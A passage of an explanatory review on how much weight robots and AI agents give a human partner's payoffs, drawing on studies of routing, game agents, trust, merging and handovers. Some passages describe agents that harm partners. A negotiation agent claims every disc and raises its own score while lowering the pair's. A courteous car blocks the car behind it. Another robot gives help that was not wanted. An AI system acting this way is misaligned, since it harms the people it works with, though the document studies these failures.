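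Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a training method in which a person and a robot swap roles in a virtual rehearsal. When the person plays the robot's part, she shows it what she would like it to do. For more complicated jobs, they found that people followed only a few main strategies, so a robot could learn these in advance and then work out which one a new colleague preferred. In both cases, the robot adopted the person's inferred reward as its own, so it acted on what it learned about her preferences.

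A partner's SVO helps to predict what she will do when her interests and the robot's conflict. Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020), in *Using a Stochastic Agent Model to Optimize Performance*, studied a game in which two players each own a square on a board and silently assign discs to one square or the other. If they agree about a disc, the owner of the chosen square gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20% of that value. An obvious compromise is to assign every disc to the nearer square.

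Mizrahi and colleagues used 380 choices by 38 students to build a model that predicted whether a player would follow this compromise. It was correct 85% of the time when it included the student's score on the SVO Slider, but only 67.9% without it, barely better than the 65.5% from always predicting that the player won't compromise.

Mizrahi and colleagues then built an agent that used these predictions to choose between following the compromise and claiming every disc for itself. Matched against the choices of other students, it earned more than agents that always did one or the other. But they measured only the agent's own earnings. An agreed disc worth 5 points adds 5 to the pair's total, while a disputed one subtracts 2, so the agent could earn more while the pair earned less.

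A robot can't usually ask a new colleague to take the Slider test. It could instead use the method Dragan describes to estimate the colleague's partner weight, counting each block the colleague passes at the shared tray as evidence that the weight is above one third. But if they will meet again, the colleague may be passing blocks only because she expects the robot to return the favour.

### Telling misreading from disregard

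A robot and its partner can do poorly together because the robot misreads the partner or because it ignores the partner's payoffs. To find out which, a designer can keep the robot's objective the same but give it a perfect forecast of how the person would respond to each of its possible actions. If the loss disappears, the original forecast was the problem, whereas a remaining loss is more likely due to the objective.

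With a perfect forecast, the robot at the crate predicts that the person will lift, so it lifts too and the pair gets its 8 points. At the tray, a self-maximising arm keeps its own block even when it correctly predicts that the person will pass, so the loss remains. Sometimes a perfect forecast increases the loss, as when the car merges into a small gap because it predicts that the driver behind will brake.

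Carroll and colleagues ran a version of this test in simulation. They trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the simulated person it would later work with. It scored far higher than the self-trained agents with the same partner, although all of them were maximising the same score. It still scored less than two self-trained copies playing together, because the simulated person was a weaker cook than a copy. The test therefore separates the loss due to misreading from the loss that no forecast could remove. The oracle robot in Liu and colleagues' experiment provided only a partial version of the test, since it knew only the person's next target and assumed that she would act optimally after that.

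With a perfect forecast, the loss can disappear even though w is still zero. If the parties meet repeatedly, a self-maximising robot may cooperate because it foresees retaliation, much as S# came to cooperate without valuing its partner's payoff. The designer also has to measure everything the person values. With a perfect forecast, the soup robot still does all the deliveries and gets the maximum score, so the designer will see no problem in the test unless the joint result includes her enjoyment.

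Nobody can predict a real person perfectly, but an experimenter can get closer by having people state their next move before the robot chooses its own. Mayer and colleagues' target game would be a good place to try this, with an agent their experiment lacked, one that knows the person's target but still plans only for its own points. If people scored just as low with this agent, their low scores with the Ignorant agent would be due to its objective rather than its lack of information.

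## How much weight should a robot give its partner's payoffs?

If a test shows that a poor joint result comes from the robot's objective rather than its forecasts, the designer can raise the robot's partner weight, w. At w = 1, the robot accepts any loss that brings its partner a larger gain. This seems to suit a designer who wants the highest sum of payoffs, but it works only if the robot measures both payoffs correctly and can still do its own job well.

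### A small weight can do better than a larger one

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,035 cars on a map of Ingolstadt, Germany. At first, people drove all of them. Self-driving cars then replaced 40% and spent 10,000 simulated days learning which routes to take. Each self-driving car tried to minimise its own travel time plus a weight times the delay it caused everyone else. To measure that delay, the researchers reran each day without that car and compared the other vehicles' travel times.

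The table shows how average travel times changed from the period when people drove every car.

| Weight on others' delay | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

At a weight of 0.1, human drivers and self-driving cars both did better than when the self-driving cars were selfish, although the self-driving cars' gain was much smaller than the variation between runs. At 0.2, human drivers gained little more, and the self-driving cars lost about a third of their advantage.

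This is surprising, because a weight of 1 would make each car count exactly the travel time it adds to the whole system, so moving from 0.1 towards 1 should have helped. A larger weight may make it harder for the car to learn, because the delay term adds up changes in more than a thousand travel times, many of which have little to do with one car's choice of route. The mixture of considerate and selfish cars may also have settled into a worse traffic pattern, as it can in Brown's road networks.

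The delay term also put the cars that used it at a disadvantage. In one version, only the 10% of self-driving cars with the most influence on traffic had the term. Their trips became 0.2% longer than before, while the selfish self-driving cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. A passenger with a choice would therefore have little reason to ride in a car with the term.

### Winning the game or helping the player

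In the online game *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. Apart from winning, the most popular goals were a high individual score, taking part in team fights, collecting resources, and "highlights", such as killing two or more opponents in a row. More players chose the individual score than victory, though the vote doesn't show how strongly they felt about either.

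Gao and colleagues started with Wukong, an agent trained only to win, and trained two new versions that also took the player's four personal goals into account. The first added the player's rewards to the agent's own. In games with a simulated human player, this agent helped the player reach her goals but followed her around for the whole game, and its team won far fewer games. The researchers considered its win rate too low to test it with real people.

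They blame the way this agent received credit. A good player reaches many of her goals without help, and an agent that is nearby gets rewarded anyway. Their second version therefore rewards the agent only for what it adds, which they call the human gain.

To calculate the gain, the researchers first have copies of the original agent play alongside the simulated player. A neural network learns to predict, for any situation in the game, how many more points the player will earn towards her personal goals. This prediction, say 6 points, is the baseline, and the researchers keep the network fixed from then on.

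They then train the new agent in further games. Suppose it helps the player in the same situation and she goes on to earn 10 points, a gain of 10 − 6 = 4. A second network, which learns only from positive gains, estimates how much a helpful action usually adds in that situation, say 3 points. Subtracting this leaves 1 point, so the action was slightly more helpful than usual. The training program multiplies that point by a weight of 2 and adds the result to its estimate of how much the action improved the team's chances. If the total is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action.

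If the player earns only the 6 points she would have earned anyway, the gain is zero and the agent gets no credit. The paper's text says that training discards actions with no positive gain, but its detailed pseudocode keeps them and would score this one 0 − 3 = −3.

The discarding step makes the gain-trained agent learn from a different signal than the agent that followed the player around. Without it, both agents would be aiming for the same weighted sum, because in this kind of training, subtracting a number that depends on the situation but not the action doesn't change the average update. The gain-trained agent's better results would then have to come from easier learning rather than a better objective.

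The 30 players then teamed up with four copies of either Wukong or the gain-trained agent, without knowing which. Half of the players were experts from the top 1%, and the others were from the top 30%.

| Result | Experts with Wukong | Experts with gain-trained agent | Others with Wukong | Others with gain-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Individual score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
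| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in fights | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

Each person played 20 games. If they split these evenly between the two agents, the experts won eight fewer games out of 150 with the gain-trained agent than with the other agent, and the other players won six fewer. Either difference could easily be due to chance. But the win rate also fell slightly over 10,000 simulated games, so some of the loss is probably real.

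Players preferred the gain-trained agent. Experts gave it an overall score of 4.19 out of 5, against 3.06 for Wukong, and the other players gave it 3.95, against 2.65. Both groups also found its behaviour more reasonable. One player said Wukong often left them "feeling isolated and undervalued". The gap may be wider because everyone was told in the instructions that their teammates would help with their individual goals, which Wukong was not trained to do. Players also had little money at stake, since a win added only $2 to the $5 they received per game.

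Giving weight to the player's payoffs did not improve joint performance, measured by games won, and probably hurt it. This complicates the claim that such regard helps. Wukong already shared the player's interest in winning, so the weight had no conflict over that goal to resolve. It only led the agent to pursue goals that the win rate doesn't measure.

If the joint result includes those goals, the answer depends on how much the player values them. Over 100 games, an expert with the gain-trained agent would win about five fewer games and get 34 more highlights. On wins and highlights alone, she would be better off with this agent if a win is worth less to her than about six highlights. But any human teammates would share the extra losses without getting her highlights.

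Raising the weight further can hurt even the player. In simulations, larger weights helped the player towards her goals but made the team win less often, until it lost so often that her individual score fell too. Gao and colleagues also tried letting the agent help with personal goals only when it estimated the team's chances of winning to be above a set level. Raising that level increased wins but reduced the agent's help with those goals.

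### Adopting a person's priorities

A robot can also have regard for a person by adopting her priorities for their shared task. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a simulated mission in which a person and a robot search a series of sites. At each site, the robot recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, and the person makes the final decision. The vehicle protects her from any threat inside but takes time to deploy.

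In the researchers' simulations, meeting a threat without the vehicle reduces health by 10 units, and using the vehicle takes 10 units of time. Suppose a person weights health at 0.7 and time at 0.3. She loses 3 weighted units if she uses the vehicle and an expected 7 times the chance of a threat if she doesn't, so she wants it when that chance is above 43%. A robot that weights health and time equally would never recommend the vehicle unless it was certain of a threat.

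At a site with a 30% chance of a threat, both partners prefer to go without the vehicle, so their different priorities don't matter, but at 70% they disagree. In the simulations, mismatched priorities likewise did little damage to trust when threats were rare but much more when threats were common.

The researchers then tested three robots with 24 students, in missions where 23 of 40 sites contained a threat. One robot assumed that the student shared its priorities. The second learned the student's priorities from her choices and used them to predict her behaviour, but based its recommendations on its own priorities. The third learned her priorities and adopted them as its own.

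| Robot | Average trust (0–1) | Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Workload (0–100) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't learn her priorities | 0.42 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
| Learns but doesn't adopt them | 0.45 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Learns and adopts them | 0.65 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

The comparison between the second and third robots comes close to isolating the effect of regard, because both learned about the student in the same way. Learning a student's priorities barely increased trust unless the robot also acted on them. Students also reported a lighter workload and felt they had done better with the third robot.

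The differences in team performance were not statistically significant, even though the researchers weighted health and time by each student's own stated priorities. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students usually had enough information to decide well without the robot, so its advice changed few decisions. A robot that acts on its own could make a bigger difference. The experiment also included no low-risk mission, so only the simulations support the finding that alignment matters less when risk is low.

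A person may not trust a robot even if it shares her priorities. Suppose both give health a weight of 0.9, so both want to use the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 11%. If the chance is 20%, the robot is right to recommend the vehicle, but four times out of five the site has no threat and the time seems wasted. In the simulations, where people judged advice by how it turned out, trust stayed low in pairs like this. Bhat and colleagues suggest that fully matching an extremely cautious person's priorities may reduce both trust and performance, and that a compromise might work better.

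### When the partner is mistaken

A person may be wrong about the task. The robot then has to decide whether to help her pursue her goal or do what would serve her best. Setting the partner weight doesn't settle this, because the weight applies to whichever payoff the designer has chosen to count.

Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table, and she heads for the left-hand door without knowing that the right-hand one would save them both 20 seconds. If the robot pulls to the right, she may follow. If she doesn't, they both lose 5 seconds before the robot gives in. If she follows with probability q, pulling to the right is worthwhile when 20q is greater than 5(1 − q), or when q is above 20%. This threshold depends on how willing she is to change her mind, but not on w, the weight the robot gives her payoffs, because each outcome saves or loses both of them the same number of seconds.

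In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) use this kind of threshold in a robot that carries objects with a person. The robot leads by default. It follows the person only when their preferred path conflicts with its own and its measure of their stubbornness, which changes over time, exceeds a set level. Mahmud, Li and Wang collected feedback from 20 people, but their evidence that the method improves performance comes from simulations.

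A robot could instead insist on its own choice every time, like the arm that always went to the better bottle in the joystick experiment Nikolaidis and colleagues describe. This may hurt performance later, though, if people lose trust in the robot and stop following it when it is right.

### Methods and how they fail

A designer who chooses a fixed weight usually has to try several values, as Psarou and Gao and their colleagues did. A value that works well for one task may work badly for the next, because the right weight depends on the units of both payoffs and on how well the robot learns. Even w = 1 can leave a pair stuck in a bad equilibrium. People may also exploit a robot that always cooperates, as students did when they cooperated less with fully cooperative agents than with fair ones.

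A social value orientation (SVO) angle is another way to set the weight. *RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) trained simulated cars to join a motorway, using SVO angles of 0°, 45° and 90°. The car's own payoff rewarded speed but penalised going faster than the car ahead. The payoff for the surrounding drivers rewarded merging near the middle of a large gap and at least as fast as the car behind.

| Angle | Collisions | Merges that forced someone to brake hard | Merges far from the middle of the gap |
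|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| 45° (equal regard) | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 90° (altruistic) | 0% | 7% | 36% |

The altruistic car had no reason to match the speed of the car ahead, and in four of its seven bad merges it was the car that braked hard. Ignoring its own payoff therefore made merging worse for other cars too. Each row covers only 100 merges, so the difference between 2% and 7% could be due to chance, and even the difference between 2% and 9% is borderline.

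In Sun and colleagues' courtesy term, the baseline for measuring inconvenience can determine who goes first. In one simulation, a human driver wants to turn right onto a road as the autonomous car approaches from her left. If the baseline is a car that keeps its speed, she would have had to wait anyway, so the car incurs no courtesy penalty and goes first. If the baseline is no car at all, or a car that helps her as much as it can, she could have turned immediately, so the car slows down to let her go.

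Courtesy towards one person can also inconvenience another. In another simulation, a car with a high courtesy weight backed up to block the car behind it so that an oncoming driver could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues admit that the weight is hard to set. A designer can estimate from human driving how considerate people are, but that doesn't settle how considerate a car should be. They suggest that a car with no passengers could be more courteous than people are, since nobody on board would be delayed.

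The weight on a partner's payoffs sets how much a robot will give up for each unit its partner gains, but it doesn't limit how much the robot gives up in total. At a busy crossing, a delivery robot that always gives up one second of its own time to save someone else two may never get across. Roboticists call a robot that gets stuck like this "frozen". Geldenbott and Leung (2024), in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, prevent this with an "inconvenience budget". The robot calculates the ideal path it would take if nobody were around, then accepts only plans whose cost is at most a set percentage higher, such as 20%.

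Geldenbott and Leung's planner also penalises the robot's later movements more than its earlier ones, so the robot turns aside early and people can see which way it will pass. In simulated head-on encounters, the planner split the effort of avoiding a collision between robot and person more evenly than several standard planners did. With one of those planners, the robot often froze and left the person to swerve around it. Geldenbott and Leung tested their planner with people mainly to show that it runs fast enough, not to measure how people benefit from it.

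A budget can block good concessions as well as bad ones. If an arm at the shared tray normally takes 10 seconds per move, a 20% budget lets it lose up to 2 seconds. It could not take 3 extra seconds to keep the tray clear, even if that saved the person 10. Geldenbott and Leung's planner also treats collision avoidance as a strong preference rather than an absolute rule. The simulated robot and person kept a safe distance, but a real robot would need a separate safety system that can override the budget.

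The robot can also search for the action with the highest total payoff for the pair. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023) did this in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, using a robot arm that handed a mug to each of 12 people 50 times. The arm chose from 12 combinations of three mug orientations, two distances and two speeds. It tried each combination once, then increasingly favoured those with the best scores.

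The score gave equal weight to the person's mental ease, her physical comfort and the arm's energy use, so her payoffs together counted twice as much as the arm's. The researchers estimated mental ease from how soon she started to move and whether she faced the mug, and physical comfort from the angles of her wrist and elbow. They included energy partly because an arm that considers only her physical comfort may make long, awkward movements that she finds unpleasant.

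The robot arm settled on the preferred orientation for seven of the 12 people, and on the preferred distance and the preferred speed for nine each. Random choices would match about four, six and six people's preferences. The experiment had no purely altruistic arm for comparison, so it doesn't show that counting the robot's energy use improved the handovers. The signals failed for two people. One forced herself to concentrate whatever the arm did, so the arm learned only from its own energy use. Another was slower to start and more easily distracted during the movements that suited him better, so the arm treated these signs of ease as discomfort.

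### When the robot misjudges what its partner gains

A robot's estimate of its partner's payoff matters as much as the weight it puts on that payoff. Suppose a robot can stop its own work for 4 seconds to fetch a screwdriver for a person. It estimates that this will save her 6 seconds, but she has another within reach and will save only 2.

| Robot's w | Score for fetching, using its estimate | Robot's choice | True change in the pair's total |
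|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | Keeps working | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 − 4 = −1 | Keeps working | 0 |
| 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Fetches it | 2 − 4 = −2 seconds |

Equal regard leads to the wrong choice here, and the selfish robot makes the right one by luck. The equal-regard robot estimates her gain at three times its true value, so at w = 1 it acts like a well-informed robot with w = 3. If it instead estimated 2 seconds when the truth was 6, it would act as if w were one third and withhold help that was worth giving. A designer who knows that a robot's estimates are usually too high or usually too low can adjust w to compensate, but this doesn't help when the errors go in both directions.

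Giving more weight to the partner's payoffs also fails when the robot mistakes harm for benefit. If the person wants to do the job herself, the robot's help may leave her worse off, and a higher weight makes unwanted help more likely. Asking her first can then be worth the interruption. Suppose helping takes the robot 1 second and is equally likely to save her 8 seconds or delay her by 6. Helping without asking gains the pair nothing on average. If asking takes 1 second of her time and the robot then helps only when she wants it to, the pair gains an average of 2.5 seconds.

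A car often has no time to ask another driver what she wants. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that drivers generally can't see where another vehicle is trying to go, so they can show regard only for things they can infer, such as the other driver's safety and comfort. Considering only these things makes a car's estimates more reliable but leaves out part of the other driver's payoff. For example, the car might brake gently to let someone into its lane when she was waiting to move in behind it. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulations by giving the car the human driver's cost function, which a car on a real road would have to learn.

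### A fair test of the weight

An experimenter could test the effect of w, the weight a robot gives its partner's payoffs, by having a person share a tray with one robot arm and changing only w. Each time the arm passed the person a block, she would gain 3 points and the arm would lose 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. The loss would vary because, with a single fixed loss, several different weights would produce exactly the same behaviour. The person would face the same choices about passing blocks to the arm. Since the points from each pass are fixed, the arm could decide by comparing 3w with its loss, without predicting what she will do next.

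The table shows what four opportunities to pass, one at each cost, should produce before the person's own passes.

| Arm's w | Blocks passed | Arm's payoff | Person's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3 | −3.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4 | −7.5 | 12 | 4.5 |

All five versions should move at the same speed, make equally few mistakes and give the same signals. The experimenter can check this with a common-payoff version of the task, in which every point gained or lost goes to both parties. Changing w shouldn't affect the arm's choices in that task, so if some versions still score higher, they must differ in something besides the weight. The arm should also consider only the present round. Otherwise, the version with w = 0 might pass blocks to get favours in return, as S# might, and the experiment couldn't separate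 regard for the partner from foresight.

Each person should work with one version for at least 20 rounds, without knowing which round is the last. The first round shows how she treats an unfamiliar robot. Later changes in her passing show whether she rewards generosity, punishes selfishness or takes advantage of an arm that always helps. The instructions should say who receives the arm's points, since people give more to a machine when another person benefits. The experimenter needs about 64 people per version, or 320 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions.

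The results should list the arm's payoff, the person's payoff, their sum and the payoff of whoever did worse. They should report blocks placed, time taken and the person's ratings of the arm separately, because none of these can substitute for the payoffs. The experimenter should also ask people afterwards whether anything mattered to them that the points left out, such as being interrupted or having to wait. The main measure of joint performance should be chosen before the first session. In *Honor of Kings*, a researcher could have reported either a loss or a gain by choosing afterwards between games won and the players' own goals.
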